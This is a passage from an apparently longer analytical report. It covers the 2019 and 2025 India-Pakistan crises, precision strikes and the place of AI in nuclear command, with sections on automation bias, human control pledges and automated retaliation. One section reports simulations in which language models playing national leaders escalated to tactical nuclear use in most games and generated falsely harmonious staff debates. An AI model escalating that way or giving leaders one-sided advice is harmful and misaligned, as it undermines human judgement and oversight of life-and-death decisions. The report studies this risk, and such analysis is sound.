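Indian officials and commentators replied that the bombs were designed to pierce a roof and explode inside, leaving only a small hole. An analyst could easily miss such a hole, since one 70 centimetres wide would fill about one pixel. But a bomb of about 900 kilograms exploding inside a school should have blown out walls or windows and scattered debris over an area of many pixels.

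Analysts in Australia found three impact points among the trees, each at a similar distance and in a similar direction from one of the buildings. Wind or poor aim would normally have scattered the bombs, so the shared offset suggests that they flew accurately to the wrong coordinates. One possible cause is an error in the height that planners entered. The school stands on a steep hill, and a bomb coming down at 45 degrees lands a metre off target for every metre of error in height. One such error would make every bomb in a raid miss, just as one shared habit could expose a whole brigade of missile trucks.

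By mid-2019 most outside specialists who had studied the pictures thought the bombs had missed, though they could not rule out some damage indoors. The pictures changed few minds in India, where the ruling party campaigned on the raid and won the election that spring, or in Pakistan, where the air force marks 27 February as a victory.

India's miss at Balakot may have helped to end the crisis. As far as outsiders can tell, neither side's bombs killed anybody in the two raids, so Khan had no deaths to avenge when he released the pilot. Each government could tell its voters that it had won. If India's bombs had hit their targets and killed 250 people, Pakistan would have found it much harder to respond by bombing open ground.

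### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. *Four Days in May* (Clary, Stimson Center, 2025), published less than three weeks after the ceasefire, remains the most careful public account of the fighting that followed.

India struck nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May. Five were in Pakistani-held Kashmir and two in Pakistani Punjab, close to the border with Indian-held Kashmir. The other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in Punjab, in a heartland that India had not attacked since 1971. India said it had hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and had deliberately avoided Pakistan's armed forces.

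General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the operation, gave a lecture about it in August 2026. According to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), he said the military chiefs had first planned to use only drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it) and guided artillery shells. Modi wanted something "big", and the defence minister insisted on Bahawalpur, which those weapons could not reach, so India had to send jets. An Indian naval attaché has said that political leaders also barred the pilots from attacking military targets, so Pakistan's air defences were intact when the jets fired their missiles. Chauhan disputes that account and says the pilots were free to defend themselves.

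Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently thought that shooting down the aircraft was not a large enough response. On the night of 7–8 May they sent drones towards fifteen places in India, by India's count. India responded in the morning by attacking Pakistani air defence radars, including one in Lahore, and both sides launched similar attacks the following night.

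The next misreading arose because Pakistan's military denied sending any drones. India thought its attacks of 8 May were a reply in kind, but because of the denial they looked to Pakistanis like fresh aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India about the drones might have thought the reply disproportionate, since the drones had gone to fairly small Indian cities while India's attacks reached Lahore and Karachi, the two largest cities in Pakistan.

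The table separates the two governments' claims from the outside evidence that Clary collected.

| | India's claim | Pakistan's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 7 May strikes | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | No reliable count; Pakistan had time to empty likely targets, so few militants were probably there |
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | No number given | 6 | Crash sites point to as many as 4 |
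| Pakistani drones, 7–9 May | Several hundred attacks, little damage | No attacks until the last night | Videos show Indian defences firing on both nights; no clear damage |
| Indian strikes, 9–10 May | 11 military sites hit | Defended Rafiqui air base | Damage at most of the air bases India named; none visible at Rafiqui or three radar sites |
| Pakistani strikes, 9–10 May | Limited damage at 4 places | "Major damages" at 15 air bases | No clear damage in satellite pictures |

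Having learned from 2019, India's air force published satellite pictures of nine of the eleven sites it said it had hit on the last night, and commercial pictures confirmed the damage at most of the air bases. The evidence of damage from smaller weapons is weaker. The largest Pakistani drone found in India carried a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of an Indian cruise missile's, so it could have done damage that satellite pictures would not show.

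Some later accounts have added errors. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, lists eight damaged Pakistani air bases, but Nur Khan and Chaklala are the same base, and so are Shahbaz and Jacobabad. That leaves six, the same number The Washington Post found damaged. Open's *Gen Chauhan established the credibility of Operation Sindoor* reports that India hit the base at Skardu, in the far north, but Chauhan has since said that bad weather stopped that attack.

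### The last night

The heaviest exchange and the diplomacy that ended it took less than a day. The times below come from Clary's reconstruction and are in Pakistan Standard Time, half an hour behind India's.

| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 pm | US Vice President J.D. Vance calls Modi and warns of a likely escalation |
| 10 May, after 1.10 am | Pakistani missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
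| About 1.45 am | Pakistan's military spokesman says India has fired six missiles that fell on Indian soil |
| About 2.30 am | India strikes Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad |
| 7.30 am | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| 8 am | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief |
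| 8.45 am | Pakistan's head of military operations rings the Indian counterpart and gets no answer |
| 10.30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says nobody has scheduled a meeting of the authority |
| 12.45 pm | The two operations chiefs speak |
| 3 pm | They agree to a ceasefire |

Vance had said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". American officials told CNN that alarming intelligence had changed the administration's mind by the next day. Clary points out that this shift came before the missile attacks and before anyone mentioned the National Command Authority, so neither can explain the call. He suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range ballistic missiles, or some change in the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but he has no evidence for either.

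Outsiders still cannot say who escalated first that night. India had probably chosen its targets before the missile attacks it reported at 1.10 am, because a strike on eleven sites takes hours to arrange. Chauhan's later account, in NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor*, fits this. He said that the air force chief asked whether to strike Sargodha, that he agreed and asked for two more targets, and that the pilots switched from Skardu to Bholari when the weather turned bad.

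Clary found nothing to support Pakistan's claim that six Indian missiles fell on Indian soil, and offers two explanations for it. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing ballistic missiles, or it may have detected signs of the coming Indian attack and misinterpreted them. Nobody outside Pakistan's military can tell which is right, but if the second is, misread sensor data would have contributed to the worst escalation of the war.

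The nuclear signal lasted three hours. By announcing a meeting, Pakistan reminded India and the United States of its nuclear weapons without moving any, and it could easily withdraw the announcement. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call between Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. He also judges that there was less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan.

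Chauhan credits India's strikes with ending the war. He told The Week in *Exclusive Interview/ General Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff* (2026) that Pakistan was promising at about 1 am to fight on for 48 hours, but by 9.15 was asking to talk. President Donald Trump said the United States had mediated through "a long night of talks". India denies this. The sequence of calls suggests that both the strikes and American pressure mattered, since Pakistan had already turned to Washington and was calling Delhi within about six hours of the attack on Nur Khan.

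Good information seems to have played little part in Pakistan's decision to stop. Clary notes that most of the important conversations took place long before Pakistan could have assessed the damage its missiles had done. Its leaders may have stopped because they believed they had hit back hard, although hardly any of their missiles appear to have reached a target. Better satellites might have shown them this that morning, but it is hard to say whether they would then have stopped or fired again.

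Contact by telephone was also slow. The two operations chiefs first spoke four hours after Pakistan's first call, and India says its officer was in meetings. Either side could have launched another round of missiles in that time. Sushant Singh, an Indian analyst, writes in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) that the line itself reportedly failed at critical moments.

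### Close to the nuclear forces

Nur Khan shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld describes damage to two roofs and to the hangar of a refuelling aircraft that was flying at the time. An Indian officer said the strike had hit an operations command centre. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate", although India says Pakistani missiles were already in the air.

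Clary does not think India was attacking the nuclear headquarters, but he notes that India's air force chose to stress how close the base was to the capital, so it clearly meant to frighten Pakistan. Indian media reported that intercepted messages showed Pakistan worrying about its command network after the strikes. Public evidence does not show whether Pakistan's leaders understood the attack as a warning or as the start of something worse.

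NDTV reported that Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos cruise missile approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre a second, so Pakistan would have detected it 30 to 45 kilometres away. That is plausible for a low-flying missile, because the curve of the earth hides it from ground radar until then. India presents the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but CISS, a Pakistani institute with the same initials as the Tsinghua centre, treats it as nuclear-capable.

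The figure of 30 to 45 seconds may not be reliable, because Sanaullah is a politician and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes such figures as unverified perceptions. Even if it is right, Pakistan did not have to decide anything in those seconds. A single missile could not have disarmed it, and its commanders would have known from the explosion whether the warhead was nuclear. The seconds would matter much more if Pakistan kept mated warheads on launchers and planned to fire them before an attack arrived.

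The other incident concerned the Kirana Hills, near the air base at Sargodha, where Pakistan is believed to have nuclear storage sites. Rumours spread in May 2025 that India had bombed the hills. India's air force denied it, and Clary found little evidence beyond false reports of a radiation leak and some unclear videos, at least one of them from years earlier.

In August 2026 Chauhan repeated that India had not targeted the hills, but added that one of its loitering munitions had probably come down there. India had sent many of them to find radars around Sargodha. They can circle for about two hours, and one that finds no target eventually comes down. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," he said, and The Week (2026) reports that he pointed to smoke in pictures from Pakistani media. NDTV reported this as confirmation. His wording suggests that he was inferring what had happened,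 which would mean that India did not know exactly where its weapon had landed.

Singh compares the incident with one from the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped small charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In both cases one side thought its action was limited and could not see how it looked to the other. The Soviet captain came close to ordering the torpedo's use, but there is no public sign that Pakistan changed its nuclear posture because of the small hillside explosion. The comparison shows how the danger might arise, but Singh's evidence that it did in 2025 is weak.

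### The two crises compared

| | February 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From terrorist attack to Indian strike | 12 days | 15 days |
| Time between later moves | About 30 hours | Under a day at first; little more than an hour on the last night |
| Indian targets | 1, roughly 40 km beyond the Line of Control | 9 on the first night, the deepest about 100 km inside Pakistan; 11 military sites on the last |
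| Pakistani targets | Open ground near military positions, by its own account | 15 places on the first drone night, by India's count; 15 air bases on the last, by its own |
| Nuclear signals | Pakistan announced a meeting of its nuclear authority; India later said it had deployed nuclear submarines | Pakistan announced a meeting, then said there was none |
| Mediators | United States, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Mainly the United States; Saudi and Iranian visits of unknown effect |
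| Known or likely errors | India shot down its own helicopter; Indian bombs probably missed | Pakistan's false claim about six missiles; a stray Indian munition probably hit the Kirana Hills |

In both crises the longest pause came before the first strike, while India's government was choosing what to do. Pakistan used the fifteen days before the 2025 strikes to clear buildings it expected India to bomb, and foreign governments had time to prepare. The gaps between moves shrank once the fighting started. The two governments could in principle have waited longer, because neither was under the kind of pressure that a fear of losing its nuclear weapons would create. Public anger and the wish to strike last seem to have hurried them more than information from sensors did.

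### Did precision help leaders to stop?

There is a good case that it did. India could hit a building in Bahawalpur without sending an army there, and Pakistan's leaders could see that no army was coming. Neither side appears to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace in 2025. Fewer than 200 people died, compared with more than 1,000 at Kargil. Clary judges that both governments calibrated their attacks and that, though each sometimes surprised the other, neither went several steps further than it had intended.

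*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) comes to a similar view after 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials and officers. It uses Mark Bell and Julia McDonald's scheme, which sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control events. McClafferty places May 2025 among the crises with weak incentives and good control. These are the conditions of the stability–instability paradox, and they help explain why both sides took such risks with conventional weapons. Most of the escalation was deliberate. India says it used the military hotline on 7 May to tell Pakistan that it was attacking only terrorist infrastructure, not Pakistani military assets. Indian analysts say India was ready to stop there if Pakistan did not respond militarily.

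The interviews may overstate how well the crisis was controlled, because people who come through a crisis safely tend to remember it as under control and few of those interviewed are likely to know what the leaders were told. The Indian and Pakistani interviewees also disagreed about how weak the incentives for nuclear use had been. If control was poorer than they remember, the events fit what Bell and McDonald call brinkmanship, in which nobody would choose nuclear war but leaders may stumble into one. The confusion of the last night fits this better than the first three days do.

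The opposing argument is based on India's first military action in each crisis. In 2016 Indian troops raided sites close to the Line of Control. In 2019 India bombed one target beyond Kashmir, and in 2025 it began by striking nine targets, four of them in Pakistani Punjab. India only threatened to fire missiles in 2019, but it fired large numbers of them in 2025. Modi called the 2025 response a "new normal" and said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Sameer Lalwani and colleagues report that Indian strategists believe the war gave India more room for conventional attacks. Pakistan's government holds that its counterattack removed that room. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) predicts that the next conflict will go further.

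India's air force lost aircraft on 7 May in an attack that left Pakistan's air defences alone for political reasons. Chauhan spoke soon afterwards of "tactical mistakes" that the air force had corrected within two days. Next time its commanders will probably ask to destroy radars and missile batteries first, so the war would start at about the level of fighting that the May conflict reached on its second day. Pakistan can foresee this, and would have a reason to fire before losing the radars that warn it of attacks.

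Wider campaigns also create more chances for an accident, however accurate each weapon is. By the combined Indian and Pakistani counts, Indian weapons reached about 35 places in the four days. If each attack had a one per cent chance of mistakenly hitting something connected with nuclear forces, the chance of at least one such hit would be about 30 per cent, compared with one per cent for a single target like Balakot. The one per cent figure is invented, but the Kirana Hills episode suggests it is not absurdly high.

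Three crises are too few to establish a reliable trend. The Pahalgam attack was a massacre of civilians, which put more pressure on Modi than he faced in 2016, and the strikes grew partly because India had weapons it lacked earlier. Clary expects the losses from the fighting to make both sides more cautious for a while. Even so, the evidence that each crisis starts at a higher level of force is stronger than the evidence that precision ended the crisis in 2019 or 2025. India's bombs probably missed in 2019, and in 2025 Pakistan agreed to stop before it knew what its missiles had hit. In both years a foreign government had to carry messages between India and Pakistan, although the two could have spoken directly.

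India's and Pakistan's conflicting public accounts of the 2025 crisis make the next one harder to limit. McClafferty found that for Indians the crisis started with the killings at Pahalgam, while for Pakistanis it started with the Indian strikes. Because of this difference, a reply that one side sees as proportionate looks like an escalation to the other. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) also treats these competing accounts as a risk in themselves.

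### What AI did in the two crises

Neither crisis provides evidence that AI changed a nuclear decision. No public account of Balakot gives AI any role in choosing the target. The errors of 2019 came from a frightened air defence crew and, probably, wrong coordinates.

The evidence for 2025 concerns conventional fighting. General Sahni's claims about the army's targeting software, including the 94 per cent figure, are the strongest on the Indian side. The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), the government's own account from four days after the ceasefire, is more modest. It praises India's air defence network and drones but describes autonomous drones with "AI-driven decision-making" as something for the future.

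Sameer Lalwani and colleagues found problems that are hard to reconcile with a fast, fused picture of the battlefield. India had trouble tracking Pakistan's air force continuously. Its networks did not connect, staff combined data slowly by hand, and one Indian colonel wrote that "data delays persisted". India now plans to use AI to fix these problems. This account and Sahni's could both be partly true, because he ran the army's systems while the air force carried out the deepest strikes.

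Sareen goes further than Sahni and credits Indian AI with helping to avoid "uncontrolled escalation". Supporting that claim would require evidence that commanders held back because of the software's output, and none has emerged. Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan made wide use of AI-enabled systems.

Of the autonomous weapons used, the loitering munitions around Sargodha came closest to affecting nuclear risk. They search for radar signals and dive at the source, which Israeli weapons of this type could do decades before the current wave of AI. The one that came down near the Kirana Hills had apparently found no target. The announcement about the National Command Authority came five hours after the strike on Nur Khan. The explosions from that strike woke people in Islamabad, so Pakistan's leaders did not need software to detect it.

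## AI advice, human judgement and nuclear command

As far as outsiders know, people made every nuclear decision in the crises of 2019 and 2025, using information that other people had gathered and summarised. AI could take over much of that gathering and summarising without having any role in a launch order. China, India and, more vaguely, Pakistan have all spoken in favour of human control, but their promises mostly concern the launch order.

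Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. It must meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must fire whenever the legitimate leader orders it, even after an enemy has bombed the capital, and must never fire otherwise.

### Where AI could enter

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), lists the main functions of nuclear command as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out commands. The table shows where AI could help and what might go wrong.

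| Task | What AI could do | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sort radar and satellite signals into missiles and everything else | A false alarm, or a real attack that nobody believes |
| Intelligence summaries | Condense hundreds of reports into a page | A leader never sees the report that casts doubt on the rest |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and revise the plan after losses | A strike on something that is no longer there |
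| Communications | Route messages around jammed or broken links and spot forgeries | A genuine order arrives late, or not at all |
| Launch decision | Recommend a launch or, in the extreme case, order one | A nuclear war that no leader chose |

Early warning has gone wrong without AI. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the warning computers. Software that fused all the sensor data before anyone saw it would remove that safeguard, unless officers still had separate access to the raw data.

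AI will probably enter nuclear command first through summaries, because busy staffs want them and a summary doesn't look like part of a weapon. By General Sahni's account, Indian commanders were already getting summaries from small language models in May 2025, though for a conventional fight. If a model condensing 400 reports for a prime minister wrongly left out one in fifty, eight would be missing, and one of them might explain that a missile convoy was on its way to a repair depot. Advisers who distrust a recommendation can argue against it, but they can't use evidence from a report they never saw.

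RSIS notes that governments keep nuclear command systems isolated and opaque, so tampering with an AI model's training data might go unnoticed until a crisis.

### Who can order a launch

In China the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, holds nuclear authority. Command decisions come from a Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing, according to an American report that Saalman cites, and lower command posts are underground, on trucks or in aircraft. The commission had seven members when Xi began his current term in 2022. After a series of purges and the investigation of two more generals in January 2026, only Xi and one general were left in good standing. A launch decision by those two would count as human control, but the general seems unlikely to argue with Xi about what the warning software had shown.

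India published a short account of its nuclear command system in 2003. A Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the "sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". An Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, advises the Political Council and carries out its orders, and a military Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The government also said it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", without saying who was in them. AI would most naturally enter this system through the Executive Council, whose staff prepare what the prime minister reads.

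Pakistan's National Command Authority, set up in 2000, includes the prime minister, who chairs it, senior ministers and the heads of the armed forces. The Strategic Plans Division is its secretariat. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, the officer who had stood between the service chiefs and the nuclear organisation. The amendment also created two posts. The army chief, Asim Munir, now also holds the first, Chief of Defence Forces. The prime minister fills the second, Commander of the National Strategic Command, from the army on Munir's recommendation.

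Pakistan's prime minister still formally heads the National Command Authority, but the officer who would run a conventional war against India now also chooses who runs the nuclear forces. This could settle disagreements faster in a crisis, but it could also prevent debate that Pakistan needs to have. If the output of the army's targeting software and the nuclear staff's assessments both reach the prime minister through one headquarters, the assessments are less likely to be an independent check on the software's errors.

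### What each state has promised

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is China's clearest commitment on the subject. In its white paper on arms control a year later, China asked only that "relevant weapons systems" stay under human control, much the same wording it had used at the United Nations in 2021. Saalman thinks the return to the older wording shows that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The change may mean less than that, since nuclear weapons are weapons systems and the 2024 statement was a bargain with one country, but the word "relevant" leaves China to decide which systems count.

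For years, India said little about AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman reports that Indian envoys refused to discuss the two together, though this is based on interviews from 2018. In 2023, Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, urged India to declare that AI would not launch nuclear weapons on its own.

India has since come close to doing so. In a statement on its website, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2025) acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the pledge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2026; News On AIR, 2026). His speech also described an Indian framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. In June an Indian ambassador told a UN meeting that responsibility for using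 force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV.

Pakistan has campaigned against autonomous weapons for longer than China or India. In 2013 it became the first government to call for a ban on them. In September 2025 its defence minister complained to the UN Security Council that India had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable missiles against another nuclear state. Pakistan has said much less about its own nuclear command.

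On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan all abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the text covered too few of the risks that AI poses to nuclear stability and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose. The Western nuclear powers objected that it left out the benefits of AI, and China's reasoning was similar.

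*Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) suggests that India agreed with the aim but did not want a rule that ignored the security of nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ballawar has worked with India's foreign ministry but quotes no official explanation of the vote.

A simpler explanation is that the resolution covers more than India and China have promised. According to UN Press, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. India's pledge and China's 2024 statement cover only the decision to use the weapons. A government could keep both commitments while letting software run the warning radars, choose the targets and write the leader's briefing. American policy since 2022 has gone further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to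 "informing and executing" a president's decision, but the United States still voted against the resolution.

The three states are more comfortable with general principles. The same Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. India voted in favour, and China and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. India objected to a reference to human rights law, according to *India’s Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). But Saalman finds that neither China nor India endorsed the declarations of the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, although Reuters reported in 2023 that China had signed the first. The 2024 text dealt specifically with human control of nuclear use.

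Pressure from states without nuclear weapons has had little visible effect. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

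These promises are all hard to verify. An inspector can count silos, but India could not tell from outside whether a Pakistani general had rejected the software's advice or never thought to question it.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. There was a human in the loop both times, but a Pentagon advisory board later found that the crews had learned to trust the software.

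Laboratory studies also show people relying too heavily on automated aids. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 per cent of the events they were meant to catch. Those with an aid that was usually right responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The participants were not officers, and their mistakes had no real consequences, but watching for rare events with a mostly reliable aid is very similar to working an early-warning shift.

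Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers behave like the public, those given a short course on a new warning system could over-rely on it more than those given no training.

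The usual safeguard is to require several people to agree, as when two or three must turn keys. This protects well against a rogue officer but much less against false information that they all see on the same screen. Two sensors that feed the same program have the same weakness.

It would help if an officer recorded a judgement from the raw data before seeing the software's conclusion, or if a separate team worked without the software. Both procedures take time, but neither India nor Pakistan can launch on warning, so their leaders would lose little by waiting for a second opinion.

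### Language models in simulated crises

A leader's staff might well ask a chatbot to draft options in a nuclear crisis, so it matters what the models suggest, even though nobody proposes to let one decide on nuclear war. In the King's College London simulations mentioned earlier, which the political scientist Kenneth Payne published in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. They played 21 games and could choose at every turn from a long list of moves, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

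At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is a worrying trait in an adviser to leaders in a crisis.

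There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The models were playing a game with a winner and had no population to lose, and their makers have since replaced them. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample. Payne had no human players for comparison, so the 95 per cent figure cannot show how much more willing the models were to use nuclear weapons than people would have been in the same game.

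*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models playing the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices significantly. When the researchers had the models write out a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Telling a model that a player was a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the outcome.

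The second finding matters more for nuclear command than the aggression does. Staff under time pressure could ask a model to argue both sides of a question and get a debate with no real disagreement. Developers could probably train a model to be more cautious, and a government could instruct it to include waiting among the options. It is harder to train a model to keep objecting like an adviser who thinks the whole premise is wrong.

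### The school at Minab

During the Iran war, people approved an American strike that mistakenly hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reports that about 120 children died, while South Asian Voices reports nearly 170 civilian deaths. Both figures could be right if about 50 adults also died, but no agreed list of victims has confirmed this.

Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Palantir, whose Maven system helped to choose targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what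 part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed, compared with the outdated intelligence and the people who did not check it.

South Asian Voices notes that wrong data can kill with or without AI, but AI increases the number of outdated files an army acts on in a day. The article reports that American forces hit 2,000 targets in the war's first four days, while the campaign against Islamic State took about six months to hit that many. If one target file in 100 was out of date, 20 of those targets would have been the wrong kind of place.

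The American military may have had enough time to check its 2,000 targets. Spending an hour on a recent image of each would take 2,000 hours, or about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts for four days. The military could have found that many analysts, and many of the targets must have been on its lists well before the war. By contrast, Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds verifying each target that the Lavender system had identified in Gaza. At that rate, one person could approve all 2,000 in a little over 11 hours.

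Outdated target data could also lead to a nuclear crisis. Suppose India's records list a Pakistani compound as a depot for ordinary artillery, but Pakistan moved Nasr launchers there two years ago. The software recommends striking the depot, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same records finds that it matches. India's 26 years of archived emissions could easily preserve this sort of mistake. Besides second checks and hotline calls like those that Khan proposed, South Asian Voices recommends regular audits of archived target data. Audits are the most practical of these measures because each country can do them in peacetime without the other's consent.

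### Automation as protection against decapitation

The main argument for taking humans out of the decision to retaliate is based on the threat of decapitation, which means killing a country's leaders, or cutting them off from their forces, so that nobody can order retaliation. An enemy that believed it could kill a nuclear state's leaders, as Israel killed senior Iranian commanders in 2025, might be tempted to try, and the threatened leaders would be tempted to launch before they were killed. The argument is that a system able to retaliate without them would remove both temptations.

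*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet system called the Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once its operators switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it tested the communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, later argued that it made the world safer because it allowed a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning to wait.

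Schwartz and Horowitz study a second possible attraction of automation, which is that it might make threats more believable. An enemy may doubt that a president would start a suicidal war, but a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to. They ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and on two samples of the British public. All participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and one of several kinds of Russian threat, randomly assigned, against countries that might help Estonia.

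Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. Threats backed by an automated launch system did better still on at least some measures in each of the three studies, though not consistently. Automation also had disadvantages for the side making the threat, since it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not.

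The experiments used imagined threats, and the British politicians who read a vignette were not under attack, so the results are weak evidence of how an Indian cabinet would respond to Pakistan in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state might be tempted to adopt such a system, though they do not recommend it. In this region the temptation would be greatest for Pakistan, which has trouble persuading India that it would fire a Nasr at Indian tanks and risk its own cities.

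Pakistan is also the country where a Dead Hand would work worst. The Soviet system treated a nuclear explosion on home soil as a nuclear attack. Pakistan plans to use the Nasr, a battlefield nuclear missile, against an invading army, quite possibly on Pakistani territory. If it did so after Indian conventional strikes had cut its communications, a system with the Soviet rules would detect an explosion and a dead link and release the long-range missiles. The Nasr would then have set off the war against cities that it was meant to prevent. Engineers could program the system to ignore Pakistani warheads, but telling it which explosion was Pakistan's would require working communications. Earthquakes are a smaller problem because radiation sensors could rule them out.

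Another reply is that people can do the same job. Even the Soviet system relied at the last step on an officer who could refuse. India's alternative chains of command, if they exist as the government said, would let a surviving minister or general order retaliation, and India's doctrine does not require retaliation within the hour. China's dispersed command posts and submarines offer similar protection. These arrangements have their own dangers, as the earlier calculation about 24 Nasr crews showed, but an officer with delegated authority can notice that something makes no sense.

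An automated system would deter an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knew it existed. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could have reassured Soviet leaders but hardly deterred American ones. If Pakistan announced such a system, India would have a strong reason to learn how it worked and to disable it early in a war. India would presumably start with the sensors and communications links, and cutting the links would meet one of the two conditions for a launch.
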